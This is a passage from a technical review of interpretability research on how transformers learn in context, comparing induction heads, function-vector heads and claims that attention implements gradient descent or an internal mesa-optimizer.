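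They also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from a 16-layer model's activations. The sum of the products of inputs and outputs (10 in the example above) became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. Both gradient descent and the ridge formula compute these quantities in that order, so the probes don't distinguish between them. That the fitted weights were readable at all is evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' version, in which those weights never appear explicitly, but it is weak evidence because a probe can sometimes work out a quantity that the model never uses.

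### Joining inputs to their outputs

In a real prompt, a question and its answer are in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also put inputs and outputs in alternating tokens, and proved that one attention layer can join each pair. They then trained a two-layer attention-only network on prompts in this format. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and it took about ten times as long to train as a network that received the pairs already joined.

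Just before the loss fell abruptly, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighboring token but to no others. The researchers concluded that the first layer learns to join inputs to outputs and that the second layer then takes the gradient step. They call copying the second crucial mechanism for in-context learning, because it puts the data into a form that gradient descent can use.

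The network closely resembles an induction circuit. Its first layer acts like a previous-token head, and performance again jumps once both layers are present. However, the first layer in this experiment joined each token to the one after it, whereas a previous-token head joins it to the one before. The researchers could not train the network with linear attention in the first layer and had to use softmax there, which fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that softmax attention easily learns to copy.

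The experiment makes it plausible that the two circuits share a first step, but it gives less evidence about the second. Inputs made of random decimals never repeat exactly, so the second layer had to do more than match identical tokens. But it performed only one step of gradient descent, which involves no error correction. On this evidence, two-layer networks that copy and those that "optimize" differ mainly in whether their inputs are symbols or numbers.

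### Softmax attention

The neat results depend on leaving out the softmax, which almost every large language model uses. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated their tests with softmax attention and reported that the networks still learned well but matched gradient descent less closely. They also added MLPs and trained the networks on sine waves, so that attention could fit a linear rule to features the MLPs had computed. These networks matched gradient descent closely, but again not perfectly.

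Blaine took the imperfect matches as evidence that these networks were running some other algorithm. If two linear models are the same up to scale, the measure of agreement between them should be exactly 1, but in these tests it was lower. Blaine was also suspicious because Blaine's team had tried replacing ordinary attention with linear versions, and the resulting models failed even on toy problems. Blaine credited the researchers with publishing the less favorable plots.

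*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of the discrepancy. In its experiments, one-layer softmax networks trained on linear rules learned different methods depending on their number of heads. A single head learns kernel regression, which is much closer to fuzzy copying than to gradient descent. Its prediction is an average of the example outputs, weighted by how similar each example's input is to the query.

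With two or more heads, the network does approximate a gradient step. Some heads attend more to examples that resemble the query, others attend more to examples that don't, and the network subtracts one group's output from the other's. For small scores, this nearly cancels the nonlinearity of the exponential. For example, e^0.1 − e^−0.1 = 0.200 and e^0.2 − e^−0.2 = 0.403, so doubling the score from 0.1 to 0.2 almost exactly doubles the difference. The result is close to linear attention with an average subtracted, which He and colleagues call a debiased gradient step. These networks predicted better than single-head ones. They also handled longer prompts than they had trained on, which linear attention does poorly.

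A single softmax head can also approximate a gradient step if the prompt is very long. Xu and Fang (2026) proved this in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* for weights they chose by hand, and showed that a stack of such heads can take several steps. They assume that inputs follow a smooth, symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve stretched in some directions. Distinct symbols don't follow such a distribution, so the proof doesn't cover copying.

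The softmax objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but only for networks trained on regression. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the one-layer linear construction but warns that practical transformers violate its assumptions and that it shouldn't be taken to explain how they learn in context.

### Regression problems and language

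Blaine's broadest objection was to the tasks. Suppose a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's. This is task location again, since the examples only make clear that the model should give a true answer rather than continue with more questions. A regression prompt leaves no such ambiguity about what to do, and it contains everything the model needs to know about the rule. It is also unclear what loss a network could reduce by gradient descent to get from three capitals to a fourth. The network would first have to turn the question into some mathematical form, and Blaine had hoped to learn what form.

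The training differed too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its ability to learn from examples was a by-product. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only to do regression from examples, so the networks' success at it is much less surprising. Still, Blaine thought a large model might fit a rule when its prompt is a list of number pairs. Tasks with invented words or made-up codes also fall somewhere between recalling a capital and fitting a line.

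Von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis broadly, for transformers trained on any task of predicting the next item in a sequence. But they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and wrote that other mechanisms might also produce in-context learning. A reader of the first version objected on a forum that the claim to understand how transformers learn in context went too far. Johannes von Oswald, the first author, agreed that it held only for attention-only transformers. He said he was trying to claim it only for the simple problems the group had studied, and that experiments on language were under way.

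## How much in-context learning in larger models depends on induction heads

The 2022 ablations only covered models with up to six layers, so there was weaker evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in larger models. Since then, several groups have removed these heads from models with billions of weights, and one has trained models under conditions that discourage copying. Their results seem to conflict, largely because some measured accuracy on tasks demonstrated in the prompt (few-shot accuracy) and others measured how much the loss falls over the course of a text.

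### Removing the heads from finished models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot accuracy in two public models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by their prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

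Some of the tasks were artificial. In one, the model had to label a four-letter string "Foo" if it alternated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, Llama did about as well as chance, which is 50% with two labels and 25% with four. With examples, its accuracy in percent was as follows.

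| Task | Examples | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

On the alternating-letter task, removing about ten heads eliminated three quarters of Llama's advantage over chance. InternLM was less affected, with its score falling from 88.1% to 73.4%. In the two-label word task, the earlier examples never included the word being asked about, such as "mango", so the heads must have been matching categories as well as identical words.

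Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut that improvement by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. On sentiment, the model without those top heads did slightly worse with examples than without. But on hate-speech detection, removing them reduced the improvement no more than removing random heads did.

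The researchers also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction requires, from each token to the tokens that followed earlier ones of the same kind. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage in most settings as removing the heads, and in InternLM it did more. This is good evidence that these heads contribute by matching, at least on the artificial tasks, where the researchers ran this test.

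In these tests, however, the prompt normally contained the right answer, such as "Foo" or "Yes", so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label will often be right. The results are therefore less informative about prompts that don't contain the answer, such as one that gives the capitals of Greece and China and asks for Egypt's. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limit, because it measured the prediction of synthetic token sequences. Removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse.

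Copying is a less obvious explanation for a result in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026). The model has 7 billion weights and reads and writes both text and speech. The prompt pairs written sentences with recordings, then gives the model a new sentence to speak that shares no words with the examples. Removing the 50 heads that best matched prefixes in speech badly damaged performance, while removing random heads did little. But Pouw and colleagues didn't check whether the same heads also carried information about the task itself.

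### Heads that carry the task

Roee Hendel's and Eric Todd's teams separately found that models condense the examples in a prompt into a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's internal state can make it produce opposites without any examples in the prompt. The attention heads that carry this representation are called function-vector heads.

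Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer.

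The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. So removing a model's best induction heads can also remove heads that help encode the task.

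Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this overlap and, like Crosbie and Shutova, found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the test while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

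This weakens Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion, but the comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for raising the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Even with separate tasks for choosing and testing, it is unsurprising that heads chosen for improving few-shot answers mattered more in the tests. Some of the heads they left intact may also do both jobs, in which case the comparison doesn't measure what their matching contributes. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking test suggests that matching matters, although blocking attention to the labels could also stop a head from working out the task.

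Function-vector heads and induction heads each include different kinds. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads write the task representation while others counteract it. Silencing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words and support word-by-word translation. When they removed the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. How much in-context learning one attributes to induction therefore depends partly on whether one counts the concept-level heads.

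### Whether copying has to come first

Induction heads could also matter indirectly, by helping other heads form. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterward. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

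Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that some heads learn induction first, and training replaces it once they have learned something more effective. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. In that case, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them did a lot of damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

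Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on 41.7 billion tokens of text. For one of them, the loss ignored any token that completed a repeated pair. If "public static" had already appeared, predicting "static" after a later "public" did not lower the loss. This rule, called HAPAX, excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the reward for learning induction.

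By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored equally many tokens at random repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so the number of ignored tokens didn't cause the drop. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever matched prefixes strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

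The group then gave both models five examples each of 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples with the right answer, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%.

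On sentiment, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was missing from the examples. It had apparently been relying on labels it could copy, so there is reason for caution about Crosbie and Shutova's classification results. The stricter test favors a model that has learned to avoid repetition, since every label in the prompt is wrong. But this can't fully explain the HAPAX model's advantage, because it also did better on capitals (42.3% against 29.6%) and past tenses (78.2% against 55.3%) in the standard test, where copying an answer helps little.

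Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and mattered for these tasks. The ability to do the tasks appeared at about the same time in both models, so the sudden rise of induction heads isn't a necessary first stage. This doesn't rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture, because the HAPAX model kept some ability to copy.

A stricter version of the rule also ignored tokens that completed a merely similar pair. It cut copying by 89%, but it also lowered average accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the right answer was not among the examples. Fuzzy matching may contribute to these tasks, but the stricter rule ignored more than half of all tokens, so it may have removed other useful training. The main comparison used one training run per model, and a check at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

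### How the results can agree

The in-context learning score from 2022 is the difference between losses at two positions, so a head can matter a great deal without affecting the score if removing it raises both losses equally. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the usual fall in loss between positions more than removing function-vector heads did, though removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more. The gap between the two kinds of head in their effect on the fall in loss shrank in larger models.

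*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models and examined how it changes with position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing the function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing the induction heads did. For later tokens, induction heads became the more important kind in two of the models.

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a fall of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the fall is still 0.4. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.25 at token 500, the fall is only 0.2. Induction heads would then account for half of in-context learning as measured by the score, and function-vector heads for none, even though removing the function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions.

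This pattern makes sense because a few lines are often enough to show what kind of text or task a model is dealing with, while a longer text keeps supplying new names and phrases to copy.

Şahin and colleagues tested the connection with copying more directly. On all tokens, the ordinary model's score jumped early in training as usual, while the HAPAX model's score got worse. When they used only tokens that exact copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. So Olsson and colleagues were largely right about the sudden change they measured, but it is poor evidence of when a model learns to infer a task.

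How much in-context learning depends on induction heads also varies with how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, one model gained layers during training and another ran the same layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than an ordinary model did, although function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads.

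Copying can also move to other parts of a network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion weights and a dedicated copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models but had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from the smallest Pythia model lowered a synthetic copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The number of induction heads in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it copies.

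### Learning tasks that copying can't solve

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied how a small network learns to infer a task. They invented three tasks, each of which labels the same 64 kinds of item differently. Each prompt shows four items labelled according to one task, followed by a fifth item for the network to label. Since the fifth item isn't among the examples, the network has to infer the task from them and get the label from its weights.

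The network improved in three steps when it had one head in each of its two attention layers. At first it picked among the labels the item could have without using the examples, with 30 to 40% accuracy. It then used the labels in the prompt, but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally, its first layer joined each item to its label and its second layer used these pairs, which brought accuracy to 100%. When the researchers used a single task and put the answer in the prompt, the network improved in the familiar single jump and formed an induction head.

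Labels can help a network even without their items. In a simpler version with two tasks and eight items, every item has its own label within a task, and the two tasks never give an item the same label. The network therefore has two candidate answers, one from each task. If one of them appears in the prompt, it must belong to another item, so the other candidate is right. The wrong candidate belongs to one of the seven other items, four of which are in the prompt, so it appears there 4/7 of the time. Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or 79%. Networks restricted to this strategy closely matched the calculated accuracy. The strategy may also help explain why language models often do almost as well with shuffled labels in their examples.

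Like an induction head, the final circuit starts by joining an item to what follows it. But it then uses the joined pairs to identify a task the network already learned in training, so it is a small example of task location, not of learning a new rule. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar order of attention in a 48-layer GPT-2 model, where earlier layers linked labels to their reviews and later layers attended to the labels. They didn't remove any heads from that model, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

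With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, although attention patterns inside the network still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve therefore can't rule out the undiscovered phase changes that Hubinger suggested might occur later in training.

In larger models, some abilities appear long after copying. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models made-up grammars in which, for example, "big" adds -or to a word, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt includes an example in which "big one zud" is "zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

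Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B didn't. At some point between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" began to affect OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the misleading example did. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to reliably write the correct answer without being offered choices at about 3.6 trillion.

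Copying wasn't simply hiding an ability the models already had. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to stop ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending, it still never wrote the correct form. But when they replaced 3% of another model's training text with documents that defined such endings and then used them, that model learned to write the correct form almost every time. The skill didn't transfer to other tests of combining rules, so it may be narrow.

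### What this does to the two readings from 2022

Copying explains the early jump in the loss-based score fairly well, but it explains much less of GPT-3's performance on tasks in its prompt, especially when the answer isn't in the prompt. That performance was the main reason people suspected an optimizer in 2020, so the reassuring view that copying makes this suspicion unnecessary is only partly supported.

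That doesn't make an optimizer likely. A function vector that makes a model produce opposites works only if the model already knows opposites, which looks more like locating a task the model already knows than learning a new one. Someone reassured by copying could reasonably be reassured by this too. But Minegishi and colleagues point out that little is understood about how circuits produce such vectors, and the process could be anything from a simple average to something more like a search.

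The newer tests better support the more cautious reading, that the 2022 models were too small to settle the matter. The balance between the two kinds of head changed with model size, so extending a result from the smallest models to larger ones would have been misleading. The newer tests used models with at most 20 billion weights, so their results may not extend to larger models either.

Removing one kind of head at a time can't show how much in-context learning depends on induction heads, because one mechanism may compensate for another. Suppose removing induction heads lowers accuracy by 5 points, removing function-vector heads lowers it by 10, and removing both lowers it by 40. Induction heads then account for 5 points if they are removed first and 30 if they are removed last. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points for induction heads and 22.5 for function-vector heads. A decisive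 experiment would measure these effects in a large model, separately for few-shot accuracy and for the loss at each position, and with and without the right answer in the prompt. In heads that carry both matching and task information, it would block each separately.

To measure the indirect contribution, researchers would also have to train models of several sizes, several times each, with induction heads suppressed from the start. Giving some of those models a separate copying component would show whether later abilities depend on induction heads themselves or only on the ability to copy.

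## Whether models trained on ordinary text run an optimizer on the prompt

The networks in von Oswald and colleagues' first paper were trained only on regression prompts, so their use of gradient descent tells us little about models trained on ordinary text. In the same month, December 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues made the bolder claim, in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, that GPT models do something similar with the examples in a real prompt. They described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on examples of a particular task.

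### Attention rewritten as gradient descent

Their argument starts with a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. A gradient step on some training inputs x_i changes W by a sum of products, each combining an input with an error signal e_i. The layer's new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Σ_i e_i (x_i · x).

The last term has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues started from attention instead. They dropped the softmax, separated the part of the sum that comes from the examples in the prompt, and interpreted that part as a change to the weights. They called the values that a head reads from the examples "meta-gradients".

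Blaine, the critic of the regression experiments, objected that one can rewrite any linear attention layer this way. Suppose an earlier position has the key (1, 0) and the value 5. Attending to it adds 5 times the match between key and query to the output. One can describe this as changing a weight matrix by 5 × (1, 0), whatever the 5 represents. In gradient descent, the 5 would have to reflect the gap between a prediction and the right answer, and the rewriting doesn't ensure that. If the rewriting were enough, a head that copies a name would also be doing gradient descent, so one can't use the algebra to tell whether a model contains an optimizer.

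Dai and colleagues also compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples, using two public GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks. In-context learning also got right, on average, more than 85% of the questions that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods changed the output of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one. Identical directions would score 1, and random changes scored about 0.

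The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks, because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in its prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning. With examples, it correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, which is no better than its overall accuracy. Across the six tasks, this share exceeded overall accuracy by 10 to 13 points, but the questions that fine-tuning corrects are probably easier than most.

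As for the similar directions, Blaine pointed out that any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. Dai and colleagues had also restricted fine-tuning to the key and value matrices and to one pass through the examples in prompt order, so several of the common properties they listed were true by design. Their analogy did suggest a new version of attention, modeled on gradient descent with momentum, that performed better than the ordinary kind, but this doesn't show that the analogy describes how ordinary attention works.

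### Real gradient steps in a pretrained model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, stated the claim in a falsifiable form. By their definition, a training algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning if a model with the examples in its prompt always gives the same output as a version that has been trained on those examples and sees only the question.

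A simple test of whether a model runs gradient descent on its prompt is to reorder the examples. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, a public model trained on natural text, with eight examples of news-topic classification in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more across these orders than when it was trained on the examples in different orders, even with training methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. The same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

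The researchers then compared the two methods on four datasets, with one to eight examples, using three measures. The first was accuracy, which counted an answer as right only if the correct label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The second was how many of the ten most probable tokens two outputs shared, and the third was how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed. The methods differed on all three measures. Shuffling the examples in a prompt changed the output less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did.

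Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which is comparable to in-context learning with a few. With one example, on every dataset, some version of fine-tuning roughly matched the accuracy of in-context learning, but the best version varied and the output probabilities still differed. In line with the task-location view, Shen and colleagues suggested that the model may recognize the task from its examples and then rely on what it already knows.

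This is strong evidence against a literal reading of "implicit finetuning", but much weaker evidence against the idea that a network fits a small internal model to its prompt. Shen and colleagues tried to address that possibility by training only the value matrix of a single layer, and found similar gaps. But they had to guess which layers to try, since they said searching every part of the network was infeasible. The internal model also might not correspond to any of the network's own weight matrices.

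The order test also excludes only optimizers that treat all examples alike. An optimizer that updates its guess after each example can be sensitive to order too. Suppose it starts with a guess of 0 and moves halfway toward each value it reads. Its guess is 2.5 after reading 2 and then 4, but 2 after reading 4 and then 2.

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in that construction's query and key matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker, because a network can carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates, where few of the entries are zero.

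### Building an objective and then solving it

In September 2023, von Oswald's group reported on transformers that had no regression prompts in training. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained them to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, except that each item was a short list of numbers. In the simplest task, a hidden matrix W turned each item into the next:

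s_(t+1) = W s_t + noise.

Every sequence had a new W, so the network could not store the rule in its weights and had to infer it from the sequence.

The researchers propose that the network does this in two stages. Its first layer joins neighboring items into pairs, which serve as a small training set. These pairs define an internal objective, which is to find a matrix Φ that makes

L(Φ) = ½ Σ_t |s_(t+1) − Φ s_t|²

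as small as possible. Later layers reduce L and apply the resulting Φ to the current item to predict the next one. Training produced this objective without anyone specifying it, which is why the group calls the mechanism a mesa-optimizer.

The evidence for the first stage is strong. In trained networks, the first layer attended to the current and previous positions whatever they contained, and a simple probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the layer's output. The researchers then hid part of the information, showing the network 5 numbers from an underlying state of 15. One item was no longer enough to predict the next, so under their theory the network should join several. Probes could now recover about four earlier items. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this joining step is also the first half of an induction head.

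The second stage is clearest in simplified networks, which used linear attention and received the pairs already assembled. After training, a one-layer network carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers with almost no loss in performance, but the resulting formula was hard to interpret as a particular algorithm.

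For standard networks, with softmax attention and MLPs, the group relied on less direct evidence. With each successive layer, probes could more accurately predict the next item and recover a version of the current item rescaled to speed up gradient descent, much as in GD++. The prediction error of a seven-layer network also fell over the course of a sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the group's own algorithm, which they had tuned to predict well and not to imitate the network.

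Almost any deep network would be expected to improve its predictions from layer to layer, so the rescaled item is more specific evidence. In a control experiment, every sequence had the same W, which the network could memorize, and the group found no evidence of an optimizer. The rescaled item was hard to recover at any depth, and even a one-layer network predicted far better than a gradient step. The tests can therefore come out negative, which makes the earlier result more convincing. Training seems to produce the mechanism only when the rule varies. Text contains both fixed rules, such as English grammar, and rules that may be unique to one document, such as the naming scheme in a piece of code.

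### Why the second stage isn't copying

An induction head could also work from the joined pairs by finding earlier items similar to the current one and averaging what came after them. But when each item is a long list of numbers, even the most similar earlier item is usually quite different from the current one. In the group's calculations, this method got worse as the lists grew longer, while the extra length affected fitting a matrix much less.

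The trained networks seemed to use the better method. For long lists, replacing softmax attention with linear attention in any one layer after the first hardly changed performance. An induction head depends on softmax to single out its matches, so these layers were probably doing something else. The argument doesn't carry over directly to text, where tokens are distinct symbols and exact matches are common.

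The networks could also do regression from examples, though they had never been trained on it. When they were given prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, their predictions improved as the number of examples grew. But their first layer joins all neighbors, including each y and the unrelated x after it, so ten examples produce ten useful pairs and nine spurious ones. The spurious pairs made the loss rise briefly before it fell. Other researchers have seen the same initial rise in large language models, but it could have a different cause there.

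### How far the evidence reached toward language

The group also designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the fitting problem completely in one go. They trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, using ordinary attention in the first layer and mesa-layers after it. The two-layer models did about as well as ordinary transformers at predicting text and on the in-context learning score. The four-layer models did somewhat worse than ordinary transformers but better than models with linear attention.

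Von Oswald and colleagues concede that this is "not sufficient to make claims" about standard transformers. They suggest that the good results make an optimizer in ordinary models more plausible, but the evidence is slight because a different mechanism could predict text equally well. MesaNet (2025), a language model whose designers gave it layers that solve a small fitting problem at each token, shows that a built-in optimizer can be useful for modeling language, but not that training creates one in a network built without it.

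### Counting and averaging in random sequences

Several studies from 2026 used sequences of symbols, which are closer to text than lists of numbers are. The researchers generated the sequences from random rules, so they could work out the best possible predictions and compare them with the network's.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which works for any chain. Alternatively, it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights.

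Identifying the chain takes less data. Suppose there are two equally common chains, and A is followed by B 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. After A B appears once, a network that only counts transitions would give B a probability of 1 after the next A. A network that has learned both chains would assign a 90% probability to the first chain, and so give B a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

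The networks learned to identify the chains when there were fewer than about 94. With more chains, they formed an induction head, which works by counting. These networks switched to identifying the chains later in training if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 (an extrapolated figure).

In the circuit that identifies chains, the first layer joins each symbol to the one before it, an MLP turns each pair into a code, and the second attention layer averages the codes over the whole sequence. Another MLP combines this average with the current symbol to look up the probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector, and it resembles the task representation in function-vector heads in larger models.

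To trace these circuits, the researchers replaced the signals between components with their average values, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. When they took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain. This is good causal evidence that the vector determines which rule the network uses. Neither circuit produces an initial answer and then corrects it, so neither is an optimizer in the sense at issue.

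When the researchers blocked the matching that induction requires, a network with enough capacity and enough variety in its training data could still use the average alone to predict chains it had never seen. So even success on a new rule doesn't show that a network contains an optimizer.

### When averaging is also an optimization step

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes its circuit as an optimizer. In the sequences it uses, each symbol depends on just one of the several symbols before it, and hidden weights determine how often that is the last one, the second-to-last and so on. The weights differ between sequences, so a network has to infer them, but it can memorize the table of which symbol tends to follow which because that table is always the same.

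They construct a three-layer transformer that does this. The first layer uses the table to divide responsibility for each symbol among the symbols before it. If the previous symbol would produce the current one with probability 0.6 and the symbol two back would produce it with probability 0.2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The second layer averages these shares over the sequence. The third multiplies the averages by a constant and applies a softmax to estimate the weights. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a constant of 4, the estimates are 0.83 and 0.17.

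This is exactly one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to weights that must be positive and add up to 1. In transformers trained from scratch, the predictions, attention patterns and learned table closely matched the construction.

But a single step of mirror descent from a fixed starting point is just an average followed by a softmax, so the circuit can be described equally well as averaging or as optimizing. The same ambiguity arose between copying and one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. Taking several steps would be a clearer case of optimization, but similar performance doesn't show that the networks do this. Running mirror descent until it converges gives the weights that best fit the sequence so far, but these predict less well than the weights after a few steps.

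The July study *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, by D'Angelo, Flammarion and two colleagues, describes a circuit that counts partial matches as well as exact ones, but gives them much less weight. In the study's sequences, the next symbol depends on several previous ones, and exact repeats of a long context are rare. The first layer copies the last several symbols forward. The second gives each earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching symbols. For a three-symbol context, if each match multiplies the weight by e², a position that matches on all three symbols gets a weight of about 403, and one that matches on two gets about 55.

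A special token at the start of the text can also take some of the attention, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations of every symbol. With two possible symbols and one imaginary observation of each, this gives the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula from the rain example. Trained networks developed the attention patterns expected from the construction and predicted at least as well as classical counting methods. Although the circuit adapts to its context very efficiently, it does so by weighted counting.

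### What would count as finding an optimizer

To show that a deployed model runs an optimizer on its prompt, researchers would first have to identify the options it chooses among and how it scores them. In the 2023 networks, the options are matrices Φ and the score is L. Researchers would then have to find where the model stores its current guess and show that later layers use the errors of that guess to improve it.

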